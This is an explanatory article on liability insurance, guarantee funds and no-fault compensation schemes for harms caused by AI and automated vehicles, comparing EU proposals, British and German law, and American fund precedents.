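# Compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation funds for harms caused by AI

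## How insurance and compensation funds work, and the 2017 proposal for robots

Compulsory insurance and no-fault compensation funds are two legal arrangements for paying people harmed by a risky activity. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others, and it is compulsory when a person or firm may not carry on the activity without it. Most people know this arrangement from driving. A no-fault fund pays for a defined kind of injury regardless of who was to blame, often in place of a lawsuit. New Zealand has run a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974.

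Lawmakers have considered both arrangements for artificial intelligence since at least 2017, when the European Parliament suggested a scheme for robots modelled on car insurance. The European Union has not enacted such a scheme. Lawmakers, scholars and insurers still disagree about whether insurance should be compulsory and, if so, whether the duty to insure should fall on the people who own and run AI systems or the companies that make them.

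### Why a harmed person may go unpaid

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. One company built the body, another supplied the model that steers it, a third adapted that model to the city's pavements, and a shop operates the robot. In most legal systems she would start with fault-based liability, under which a defendant owes her money only if she shows that it was careless. She would have to work out which of the four was at fault, and how, from logs and software that she does not have. She could instead sue the producer over a defective product. She would not have to prove carelessness, but the EU directive in force in 2017 still required her to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Even if she won, the company that owed her compensation might be unable to pay.

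The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) states the problem of proof more strongly in its preamble. According to the preamble, existing rules cover cases where a robot's act can be traced to a particular human who could have foreseen and avoided it. Once robots make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible". This seems overstated, because the same preamble accepts that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, and a strict liability rule can specify in advance who pays.

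Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. If the shop were strictly liable for its robot, the pedestrian would need to show only that the robot broke her hip. Steven Shavell, a Harvard Law School economist who has written much of the theory on liability, concluded in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) that strict and fault-based rules both give people a reason to take care but differ in who carries the risk. When an accident happens despite everyone's care, the victim bears the loss under a fault-based rule, while the party that caused the accident bears it under a strict rule.

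Neither rule helps the pedestrian if the shop cannot pay damages, but liability insurance does, up to the policy's limit. Because the insurer pays only what the policyholder owes, requiring insurance under a fault-based rule would do little for a pedestrian who cannot prove that the shop was at fault.

Some shops will ignore a mandate to insure, and some robots will leave the scene before anyone identifies their owners. A guarantee fund pays victims when the responsible party is uninsured or cannot be identified. American states set up such funds for road accidents. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, described them as gap-fillers and cited New Jersey, where motor insurers contributed to the fund. Insured drivers presumably end up paying for uninsured ones.

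A no-fault fund helps the victim most. She need not show that anyone was careless, or choose which of four companies to claim against. She does have to show that her injury is of a kind the fund covers, which is easy for a broken hip and much harder for a job she may have lost because of a faulty screening program. The fund's weakness is that a careless company pays in the same amount as a careful one unless contributions rise with risk.

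### The judgment-proof problem

When a company cannot pay for the harm it does, victims may go uncompensated. Economists also care about this because a company that cannot pay for the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Shavell called such parties "judgment proof".

If a firm with 100 million in assets has an AI system with a 1% risk of causing 1 billion in harm, the expected harm is 1% of 1 billion, or 10 million. But the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of 100 million, or 1 million. A precaution that costs 3 million and eliminates the risk would leave society 7 million better off, but the firm would decline it because it would be spending 3 million to save 1 million.

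Shavell (2005) gave the general form in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer minimises *x + p(x)* min(*y*, *h*), where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. The two levels of care are the same only when the injurer's assets are at least as large as the harm. Below that point, a poorer injurer takes less care.

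If the firm must now hold full cover of 1 billion, at a premium equal to the expected harm, the result depends on whether the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution. The figures are the firm's expected costs, in millions.

| Situation | Without the precaution | With the precaution | The firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 | 3 | Rejects it |
| Full cover, insurer observes the precaution | 10 | 3 | Buys it |
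| Full cover, insurer cannot observe it | 10 | 13 | Rejects it |

In the middle row, the premium falls from 10 million to zero once the insurer has verified the precaution, so the firm gains by spending 3 million on it. In the bottom row, the insurer charges 10 million with or without the precaution, so taking it only adds to the firm's expenses.

The bottom row is worse than having no insurance. If a cheaper precaution, costing half a million, also removed the risk, an uninsured firm would buy it to avoid losing 1 million. A fully insured firm whose insurer did not observe its precautions would not. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Shavell illustrated it with an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry a $1 billion policy on its nuclear plant. With its own money no longer at stake, the utility might skimp on inspections and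 staff training if doing so did not affect its premium or cover. Shavell noted that insurers can check fairly cheaply whether a client has installed a safety device, but find it much harder to check how people behave. Much of an AI company's safety work, such as testing before release and monitoring afterwards, looks closer to behaviour than to a device, so the condition that insurers observe precautions is hard to meet.

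Even if the insurer cannot observe a firm's precautions, compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the average risk of its business. For example, a system might earn a firm 5 million but cause 10 million in expected harm that no precaution could reduce. An uninsured firm would launch it because its own expected loss is only 1 million, and society would be 5 million worse off. A 10 million premium would make the launch unprofitable.

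The case for making cover compulsory is that the firm has little reason to buy it when most of the premium would protect other people. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For the AI firm, the share is nine-tenths. A firm that cares only about average outcomes will never buy such a policy voluntarily. A firm that dislikes risk may buy one, but only if its assets exceed a threshold, so the firms that most need insurance are the least likely to buy it.

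The right size for the required policy depends on whether the aim is deterrence or compensation. In the example, if the insurer can observe the precaution and price the policy accordingly, cover of slightly more than 200 million is enough to make the 3 million worth spending. But if a firm with that much cover skipped the precaution anyway and the accident happened, victims would be about 700 million short.

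Shavell showed that fault-based liability handles the problem somewhat better than strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether. Suppose the firm has 400 million in assets and the 3 million precaution only halves the risk. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose 4 million without the precaution and 5 million with it (3 million for the precaution plus 2 million in remaining liability), so it doesn't take the precaution. Under a fault-based rule with the precaution as the standard of care, the firm expects to lose 4 million without the precaution and only 3 million with it, so it takes the precaution. But a court must be able to tell whether the firm took the precaution, which is what our pedestrian was struggling to prove.

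An alternative to insurance is to admit only companies with enough money of their own. A minimum asset requirement does not weaken companies' incentives to take care, and Shavell found that it can work better than compulsory insurance where insurers cannot observe that care. But it can exclude owners who could easily pay for the damage they are expected to cause. For example, a chemical plant might be capable of causing several million dollars of damage while its expected damage is only $100,000. Companies that can borrow against future profits should be able to pay premiums, so Shavell favoured full compulsory cover for them, provided insurers can observe care.

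He made an exception for cases where the people at risk are a firm's own customers and understand the danger. Those customers will pay less for a riskier product, so the firm already has a reason to make it safer, and financial requirements tend to do more harm than good. On this reasoning, the case for a mandate is stronger for harm to the pedestrian, who never chose to deal with the robot, than for harm to the shop that bought it. However, buyers of AI systems may not understand the risks well enough for the exception to apply.

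### The 2017 resolution

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on civil law rules for robotics. The request was not binding, but the Commission had to give reasons if it refused (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017).

Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the official minutes, cited here in their Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). The summary in Parliament's legislative database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), incorrectly gives the result as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The minutes show that 451 to 138 was the result of a separate vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in a recital about strict liability.

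Parliament asked the Commission to decide, after an in-depth evaluation, between strict liability and what it called a risk management approach, which focuses on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. In paragraph 57, it described an obligatory insurance scheme, "as is already the case, for instance, with cars", as a possible answer to the difficulty of allocating responsibility. It added that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas insurance for robots should take into account every potential responsibility in the chain.

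This could be a large improvement for the pedestrian, but Parliament left open whether one policy would cover all four companies. If it did, she could claim on it at once, and the insurer could then seek repayment from whichever company was at fault (a recourse claim). If each company only had to hold its own policy, she would still have to work out whom to sue, though she could be more confident that the losing company could pay.

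In paragraph 58 Parliament added a guarantee fund for cases where no insurance exists, again modelled on motor insurance. In paragraph 59 it listed further possibilities for the Commission to study, including a fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage. There might be a single fund for all smart autonomous robots, or one for each category. Contributors might pay once, when a robot went on sale, or periodically throughout its life. Each robot would have a number in an EU register, where anyone dealing with it could look up its fund, the contributors, and any limits on liability for property damage.

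The pedestrian could have used the register to find out where to send her claim. The choices about contributions matter more for safety. A single fund spreads losses most widely, but at a flat rate the makers of robot lawnmowers would subsidise surgical robots. Periodic contributions could reflect what the maker or owner learns or neglects after the sale, which a one-off fee cannot, but only if someone adjusted them to the robot's record.

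Parliament also suggested that manufacturers, programmers, owners or users could have limited liability if they contributed to a fund or jointly took out insurance. This is the most doubtful item on the list, because a cap on liability can weaken a rich company's incentive to take precautions just as a lack of assets weakens a poor one's. With liability capped at 100 million, a firm worth 5 billion would turn down the 3 million precaution, as the smaller firm did, unless its contributions or premiums reflected the risk. The idea is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, which insisted that, except for property damage, victims should not recover less merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. The two are compatible only if the fund or the insurer pays whatever the capped party does not.

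The last option drew the most opposition in the chamber. Parliament suggested that the Commission might, in the long run, consider a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". An attempt to delete this item failed by 285 votes to 313. Companies are also legal persons, but they usually own something, whereas a robot owns nothing unless someone gives it money or insures it. Without that, an electronic person could not pay damages, and its owner could use it to avoid liability. Making it pay requires an insurance policy or a fund, and once those exist it is hard to see what the legal personality adds. Parliament said in paragraph 56 that, at least for the present, responsibility had to lie with a human.

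According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, one response to the request for a liability law was that EU laws such as the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive already applied to robots. Those directives concern how safe a product must be, but they do not determine who pays when it hurts someone.

Parliament did not settle on who should take out the insurance. In paragraph 59 of its 2017 resolution, it referred to "producers, or owners". In the annex, which set out its requests for the directive, it called more firmly for an obligatory scheme and suggested basing it on a duty on the producer to insure. Its 2020 text centred on the operator, meaning a person who controls a risk connected with running an AI system.

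## The case for requiring owners and operators to insure

People who want owners and operators to insure usually compare AI to cars. Driving puts other people at risk, so the law makes drivers guarantee in advance that they can pay for the damage. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), known as the Voss resolution after its drafter, Axel Voss, applies this reasoning to AI. Whoever creates or maintains a risk to the public should reduce it beforehand or pay for the harm afterwards. An AI system's operator controls a risk much as a car's owner does, and is often the first party a victim can identify. Passers-by may not know that an AI system is running, and they have no contract with anyone behind it.

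Supporters of operator insurance also argue that it would make claims simpler for victims. Without it, the pedestrian whose hip the delivery robot broke would have to choose which of four companies to pursue. If the shop had to insure, she could claim on its insurer, which would pay her and then argue with the other three companies over who should bear the cost. The insurer is better placed to do this than she is, because it can afford engineers and lawyers and may see the same fault in dozens of accidents.

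Achieving this takes both a duty to insure and a law that makes someone liable without proof of fault. Britain and Germany both have such a law for self-driving cars, though the two laws work differently.

### Britain makes the insurer liable

British motor insurance normally covers a driver who has carelessly hurt someone. When a car drives itself, there may be no careless driver and so no claim for the policy to pay. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 therefore makes the insurer itself liable to the victim. The law firm Clyde & Co calls this the "single insurer" approach in *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018).

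If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or other public place in Great Britain, the insurer must pay for the resulting damage. The victim must show that the car caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. A partial cause is enough, but the Act does not specify what counts as a cause when, for example, someone steps out in front of a car that brakes as hard as it can.

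Compensation for death or injury is unlimited. Compensation for property damage is capped at the ordinary compulsory-insurance limit, currently £1.2 million per accident, and the insurer does not have to pay under this rule for damage to the car itself. Some public bodies are exempt from compulsory insurance. If they use the exemption, the vehicle's owner is liable instead of an insurer.

Suppose a privately owned car, driving itself, hits a pedestrian it failed to detect crossing the road. Her losses come to £200,000, but she was looking at her phone, and a court finds her 25% responsible. The ordinary contributory negligence rules apply as if the car's behaviour were the insurer's fault, so the insurer pays her £150,000.

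The car's owner, who was in the driving seat, has broken his wrist. A conventional policy would not normally compensate a driver for his own injury, but under the 2018 Act the insurer owes him compensation too. If the accident happened wholly because he negligently let the car drive itself when that was not appropriate, the insurer would owe him nothing, but the pedestrian would still have her claim.

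Now suppose the crash happened directly because the owner failed to install a safety-critical software update. If he knew, or ought to have known, that the update was safety-critical, the policy may exclude or limit his claim for the wrist. The same applies to software alterations that the policy prohibits, if he made them or knew about them. Neither exclusion affects the pedestrian's claim. The insurer pays her the £150,000 and can then recover it from the owner, as far as the policy allows. If he cannot pay, the insurer bears the loss that she would have borne without insurance.

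Suppose instead that the owner did everything right and the car's software was defective. Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the pedestrian's compensation, anyone else who was liable to her for the accident has the same liability to the insurer, which has two years to sue.

The insurer therefore claims £150,000 from the manufacturer, and it must prove carelessness or a defect under product liability law, as she would have had to. If it cannot prove either, it bears the whole loss. If it had settled with her for £130,000 and then recovered £150,000, it would have to pass the extra £20,000 on to her.

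So the 2018 Act moves the problem of proof from the victim to the insurer, which is better able to deal with it. This helps victims a great deal. The effect on safety is less certain, because the manufacturer pays only if the insurer sues and wins. An insurer will rarely hire software experts to recover £5,000, though it might if the same defect had caused a hundred such claims. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two American law professors, would remove the need for that lawsuit by having manufacturers pay victims directly.

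Premiums may put some pressure on manufacturers even when insurers fail to recover their payouts from them. Insurers will learn which models crash most and charge more to cover them, and buyers will presumably prefer cars that are cheap to insure. But this works slowly, and an owner can do little about the software in a car he has already bought.

Recourse also depends on data that the manufacturer or operator is likely to hold. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, explains that insurers will need to know whether the system was driving at the time of the collision. If it was, the insurer pays without proof of fault and may pursue the manufacturer. If the owner was driving, an injured pedestrian would probably claim against the same insurer but must prove that the owner was careless.

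The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, recommended requiring companies to disclose such data to insurers. They also wanted companies to keep it for 39 months, to cover the three-year time limit for injury claims plus three months to retrieve the data. The Department for Transport accepted the case for disclosure but in December 2025 was still considering whether to make either step mandatory. The law firm DWF warned in *Clearing the road ahead*, published in June 2026, that liability will be hard to establish without time-stamped records of whether the car was in autonomous mode.

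The British government is working with the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the country's guarantee fund for road accidents, on a way to compensate people hit by uninsured automated vehicles.

### What the 2024 Act changes

Schedule 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 amends the 2018 rules but leaves the insurer liable to the victim of a crash. Some commentary wrongly describes the Act as making manufacturers strictly liable. The Act mainly changes which vehicles the rules cover. The 2018 Act covers vehicles on a list that the transport secretary keeps. The amended version would cover vehicles that the transport secretary has authorised, and a vehicle would be "driving itself" whenever an authorised feature was engaged. This should cause fewer arguments than the 2018 test, which depends on whether anyone was controlling the vehicle or needed to monitor it.

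The confusion may come from two other parts of the 2024 Act. One protects a person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, but not from compensation claims. The other requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which owes the regulator a general duty to keep the vehicle up to the legal standard.

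A victim could still get redress for a breach of this duty. According to the law firm CMS in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may issue a redress notice when a company has broken a regulatory requirement and road users have suffered loss. This differs considerably from strict liability because it depends on a breach and on a minister's decision.

The company must also be of good financial standing. The Department for Transport has asked how insurance might help show this, which could eventually lead to a form of insurance requirement for manufacturers too.

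In the version of the 2024 Act updated to 12 June 2026, most of this was not yet in force, including the authorisation scheme and the amendments to the 2018 Act. A wider offence of tampering, which now covers a vehicle's software, took effect in January 2026, and the permit scheme for driverless passenger services followed in May. According to its guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government intends to implement the rest in the second half of 2027, and its pilot schemes will rely on the list under the 2018 Act until then.

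That list, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), was still empty in May 2026. In September, Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) reported that the service runs under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had yet launched in Europe. British insurers have therefore probably never paid a claim under the 2018 rules, so supporters of operator insurance can cite the law's careful design but not yet any evidence of how it performs.

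### Germany makes the keeper liable

Germany needed fewer changes because it has held a motor vehicle's keeper strictly liable since 1909. The keeper is roughly the person who runs the vehicle and bears its costs, usually the owner. Under the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*), the keeper must pay for death, injury or property damage arising from the vehicle's operation, unless the cause was force majeure. A separate law requires the keeper to insure, and victims can claim directly against the insurer. The keeper's liability never depended on how well anyone drove, so it still applies when software drives.

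In 2017 the German parliament allowed drivers to hand control to automated systems, provided they remained ready to take it back. It also doubled the ceilings on strict liability for accidents that these systems cause, from €5 million to €10 million per event for death and injury, and from €1 million to €2 million for property damage. The higher ceilings are justified because a victim can normally claim more than the ceiling by proving that the driver was at fault, but when the car was driving itself there may be no fault to prove.

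A further amendment in 2021 allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A person called the technical supervisor monitors them remotely and can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The keeper's compulsory insurance must now also cover the supervisor's liability. The amendment also removed the exemption from strict liability for vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h when they drive autonomously.

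The German and British rules give our pedestrian much the same protection. The German rule might be slightly easier for her to use, since it requires only that the harm arose from the vehicle's operation. The car's owner is better protected in Britain, because German strict liability does not protect people who were themselves engaged in operating the vehicle, which on the usual reading includes someone in the driving seat while the system is on.

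Both countries could build on an insurance requirement that almost every motorist already met, a market that had priced car insurance for decades, and a register linking each vehicle to a responsible person. Most AI systems have none of these. Even EU motor-insurance law covers only vehicles that can exceed 25 km/h, or that weigh more than 25 kg and can exceed 14 km/h, so it excludes a pavement robot that moves at walking pace.

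### The European Union's attempt to go beyond cars

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies was more cautious about insurance than the European Parliament had been in its 2017 resolution on robots. The group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), concluded in finding 33 that compulsory insurance becomes more suitable as the potential harm becomes more frequent or severe, and as operators become less able to compensate victims themselves. This is close to Shavell's argument about judgment-proof companies, and it does not support requiring insurance for every AI system.

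Finding 34 describes a guarantee fund rather than a no-fault fund. The experts thought that compensation funds could protect people who are entitled to damages under the liability rules but cannot collect them. They also thought that if lawmakers made insurance compulsory, a fund should cover harm from uninsured or unidentified technology.

The European Parliament's 2020 resolution turned these ideas into a draft regulation. Operators of high-risk AI systems, which an annex would list, would be strictly liable for the harm those systems caused, even if the operator had been careful or the system had acted autonomously. For all other AI systems, a court would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise, and the operator would not have to insure.

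Article 4(4) set out the insurance duty for high-risk systems. The "frontend operator", which benefits from running the system and has some control over its risks, would have to insure the system's operation. The "backend operator", which continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, would have to insure its services. In our example the shop is the frontend operator, and the company that supplies and updates the robot's model might be the backend operator.

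The pedestrian could claim the full amount from either of them, so she would not have to work out how they share responsibility. The one that paid could then recover a share from the other, in proportion to the control each had over the risk. An insurer that had compensated her would take over her claims against anyone else liable for the same damage. If the robot was defective, the shop could also claim against its producer under product liability law.

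However, if the backend operator also counted as the producer, its liability would usually fall under product liability law instead. The strict rule could then exclude the company with the most control over the software. The European Parliament conceded that a backend operator might have more control over the risks than a frontend operator. This weakens the comparison with a car's owner, because a shop can decide where and when its robot runs, and whether to install updates, but it cannot retrain the model.

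The ceilings on what an operator would owe were low, at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If one operation of a system harmed several people and their claims together exceeded the ceiling, each payment would shrink in proportion.

Suppose a driverless bus crashes and injures ten people, causing each a loss of €500,000. The operator owes only €2 million of the €5 million total, so each person receives €200,000, or 40% of their loss.

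| | Britain (2018 Act) | Germany (automated driving) | European Parliament's 2020 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is strictly liable | The insurer | The keeper | The operator of a high-risk system |
| Ceiling for death and injury | None | €10 million per event | €2 million per operation |
| Ceiling for property damage | £1.2 million | €2 million | €1 million |
| Payment to each of the ten passengers | €500,000 | €500,000 | €200,000 |

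The resolution's explanation for the low ceilings is hard to follow. Recital 16 justifies a lower figure than in product liability law because the regulation concerns harm to a single person from a single operation, but Article 5(2) applies the same €2 million limit to the combined claims of everyone that operation harms. The drafters probably wanted a sum that could be insured affordably, since they worried repeatedly that high premiums would hold back innovation.

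The ten passengers could sue the bus's producer for the remaining €300,000 each, since the draft left product liability claims intact. But they would have to prove a defect, the kind of difficulty the strict rule was supposed to spare them.

The passengers could also hope for compensation from a fund, although the European Parliament was wary of this approach. In paragraph 25 it rejected using a publicly funded EU compensation mechanism to fill gaps in insurance. In recital 22 it encouraged member states to set up special funds for a limited time, in exceptional cases where collective damage significantly exceeded the ceilings. Such funds could also pay for harm from a system that the EU had not yet classified as high-risk and whose operator was therefore uninsured. Member states would not have had to create these funds, so the passengers' chance of full compensation might have depended on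 which country the bus crashed in.

The resolution also recognised that insurers lacked the claims data to price these risks, an objection insurers have raised themselves. It asked the Commission to work with them on new kinds of insurance policy, and suggested considering whether a policy could cover the product instead of the responsible person.

### What the EU enacted instead

The Commission did not take up Parliament's draft. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive that kept fault-based liability and made fault easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The proposal did not include strict liability for operators or a duty to insure.

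The proposed directive postponed to a review the questions of whether some operators should be strictly liable and whether insurance cover was needed. Member states would have had two years to put the directive into national law, and the Commission would then have had up to five more to report. The report could therefore have come as late as seven years after the directive took effect, and any law based on it would have come later still.

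Even this did not happen. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants still do not have to prove carelessness, and courts can now presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. The directive sets no EU-wide ceiling on compensation. These rules would help the pedestrian claim against the companies that made the robot and its software, but not against the shop, unless the shop had substantially modified the robot or fell within one of the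 directive's rules for importers and sellers.

The directive does not require manufacturers to insure. It only asks the Commission to include the availability of product liability insurance in its regular reviews, the first of which is due by December 2030. Article 8(5) covers victims who go unpaid because no company can be held liable under the directive, or because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. Member states may compensate these victims through existing national schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money, but they don't have to do either. If a state has no such scheme and the robot's maker has gone bankrupt without insurance, the pedestrian may win her case but collect no damages.

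## The case for making manufacturers and AI developers bear the cost

In Britain and Germany, the manufacturer of a driverless car pays for a crash only if someone, usually an insurer, proves that the manufacturer was careless or the car was defective. Some scholars would make the manufacturer pay without that proof. The manufacturer, not the owner, decides how the car drives. If it had to pay for every injury, it would weigh the cost of those injuries against the cost of preventing them, and would add the cost of any it did not prevent to the price of the car.

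Many of the same people want the whole industry to help pay for harm caused by any one company, because ten companies together might be able to pay for a disaster that one could not. Companies that expect to pay for each other's accidents also have a reason to watch each other, although they may become less careful themselves if the others will pay.

### A fund paid for by carmakers

*Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Abraham and Rabin, 2019) sets out the most detailed plan for cars, called "manufacturer enterprise responsibility". Congress would enact it as a national scheme overriding state law, and it would start once about 25% of registered vehicles could drive themselves without needing a human to take over.

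Carmakers would then finance a federal fund for anyone physically injured by the operation of a driverless car, including passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. Nobody would have to prove a defect. A pedestrian who stepped directly in front of a car would get nothing, but one who was only partly to blame would not have her payment reduced, whereas in Britain she would. She would do worse than in Britain if the accident happened because the owner had neglected a software update, since the fund does not cover injuries caused by an owner's negligence. She would presumably have to sue the owner.

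The fund would pay medical bills, apart from small charges like those in a good health plan, and up to $1 million in lost wages. It would also pay up to $500,000 for pain and suffering from a lasting injury, and up to $1 million to heirs for a death. It would not cover property damage, which people would insure for themselves.

In return, victims would lose the right to sue carmakers, parts suppliers and operators over these injuries, even if the brakes had failed. They could still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct where state law allows it, and could sue outsiders such as hackers. Abraham and Rabin wanted to avoid lawsuits over whether a crash was caused by the brakes or by software that failed to allow for them. Carmakers could settle that question with their suppliers by contract.

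Carmakers would at first contribute according to market share and then, once there was enough data, according to how often and how badly their cars injured people. The second method gives them a much stronger incentive to prevent injuries. Suppose two carmakers each have half the market, and the fund pays out $1 billion a year, $800 million of it for injuries involving the first company's cars. That company could halve its injuries by spending $250 million a year. If contributions follow market share, its bill falls from $500 million to $300 million, which saves less than the company spends. If contributions follow claims, its bill falls from $800 million to $400 million, so the improvement is worth making.

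Abraham and Rabin thought owners' premiums would put less pressure on a manufacturer than a bill from the fund, because the manufacturer would notice a bill much more readily than sales lost to higher insurance quotes, which it would have to estimate.

The plan is harder to apply to collisions with cars that people drive, which would still make up three-quarters of all cars when the scheme began. Abraham and Rabin considered letting the people in those cars claim on the fund, letting them keep their right to sue, or requiring them to buy their own cover, but did not firmly choose. The law professor Kyle Logue, writing for the Cato Institute, would avoid the problem by making carmakers liable for accidents involving all cars. But carmakers would then also pay for crashes caused by drunk drivers, whom they do not control, even though control was the reason for charging them.

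Ryan Calo, another law professor, thought the original plan sensible for the way people use cars today. But in *Commuting to Mars* (Calo, 2019), he objected that driverless technology might radically change how people use cars. Technology companies or cities might own fleets, and few individuals might own a car. He thought it unwise to stop states from experimenting when so much was uncertain, and pointed out that workers' compensation, the apparent model for the plan, varies from state to state. He also asked why cars should have such an elaborate scheme when delivery carts and surgical robots raise the same problems of proof.

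Abraham and Rabin replied in *The Future is Almost Here* (2019) that doing nothing was also a choice, because it would leave courts to apply product liability law to software they could not readily assess. They argued that if Google or Uber became the dominant maker, it could contribute instead of Ford. They also argued that the 25% threshold allowed time to see how transport developed, and that Congress could deal with other robots later.

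They seem right about fleets, since someone will still make the cars. The threshold is a weaker answer because a robotaxi can cover many times the distance of a private car. Driverless vehicles could therefore account for a large share of traffic and injuries well before they make up a quarter of registrations.

### How a no-fault fund works in practice

The United States has had a no-fault fund for vaccine injuries since 1988. People who believe a vaccine has injured them petition the Court of Federal Claims. *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program; List of Petitions Received* (2026), from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the programme, outlines the procedure. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If a petitioner's injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the petitioner must prove that it did.

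A tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents funds the US vaccine injury compensation programme, according to HRSA (2025), so a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine contributes $2.25. Successful petitioners can recover medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable legal fees, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000.

According to HRSA (2026), just over half of the 26,670 petitions decided by August 2026 had failed. The programme had paid about $5.6 billion. Petitioners have done better more recently, winning compensation in about three-quarters of the decided cases filed between 2006 and 2024.

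A no-fault fund can still involve many disputes, mostly about causation. These should be manageable for car crashes but would be much harder to resolve for, say, suicides allegedly encouraged by a chatbot. The vaccine tax also gives manufacturers no reward for reducing injuries, since the rate per disease is the same whatever a vaccine's safety record. This may be tolerable for products that a regulator tests before sale, but most AI systems don't go through anything similar.

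### The nuclear precedent

A carmakers' fund would mostly pay for many separate crashes, none large enough to bankrupt it. Companies that build the most capable AI models might cause a single disaster that costs more than they can pay. People who want to insure against this usually look to nuclear power and the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as models.

The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners responsible for all the harm a nuclear accident does to the public, and takes away most of their defences after a severe release of radiation. In exchange, it caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current figures.

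| Harm from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's private insurers |
| Next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor |
| Next $0.8 billion or so | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

The first layer is cheap: owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site for it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025). The second layer costs owners nothing until an accident happens, and then they pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor. Victims of a very large accident could therefore wait more than six years for the full amount.

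Supporters say the scheme has given victims a secure source of compensation at little cost to taxpayers. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families. But they paid only about $71 million in total, and no accident has reached the second layer. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American scheme would cap liability for a similar accident at about $48 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against its worst accidents.

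### Applying it to AI developers

Cristian Trout, then an independent researcher, adapted the scheme for frontier AI developers in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Trout proposed special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected.

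A developer would be strictly liable for such an event, up to a fixed sum, and would have to insure against that liability. Its liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, the hospital or bank that used its model.

Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to sell, because insurers don't have to set money aside for several defendants in the same disaster. But the nuclear scheme puts this liability on the reactor's owner, who runs it, not the company that built it. Read literally, the precedent favours holding the businesses that use AI liable. Trout relied instead on economic research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users can do less about it as models become more autonomous. That seems plausible when a model escapes its developer's controls, but less so when a bank connects a model to its payment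 system without any checks.

He defended the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the cap is well above what the developer could pay, and insurance covers the difference, victims are better off than they are now. He doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. His argument works for a start-up, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, is worth trillions of dollars, and a $200 billion cap could reduce such a rich company's incentive to take care.

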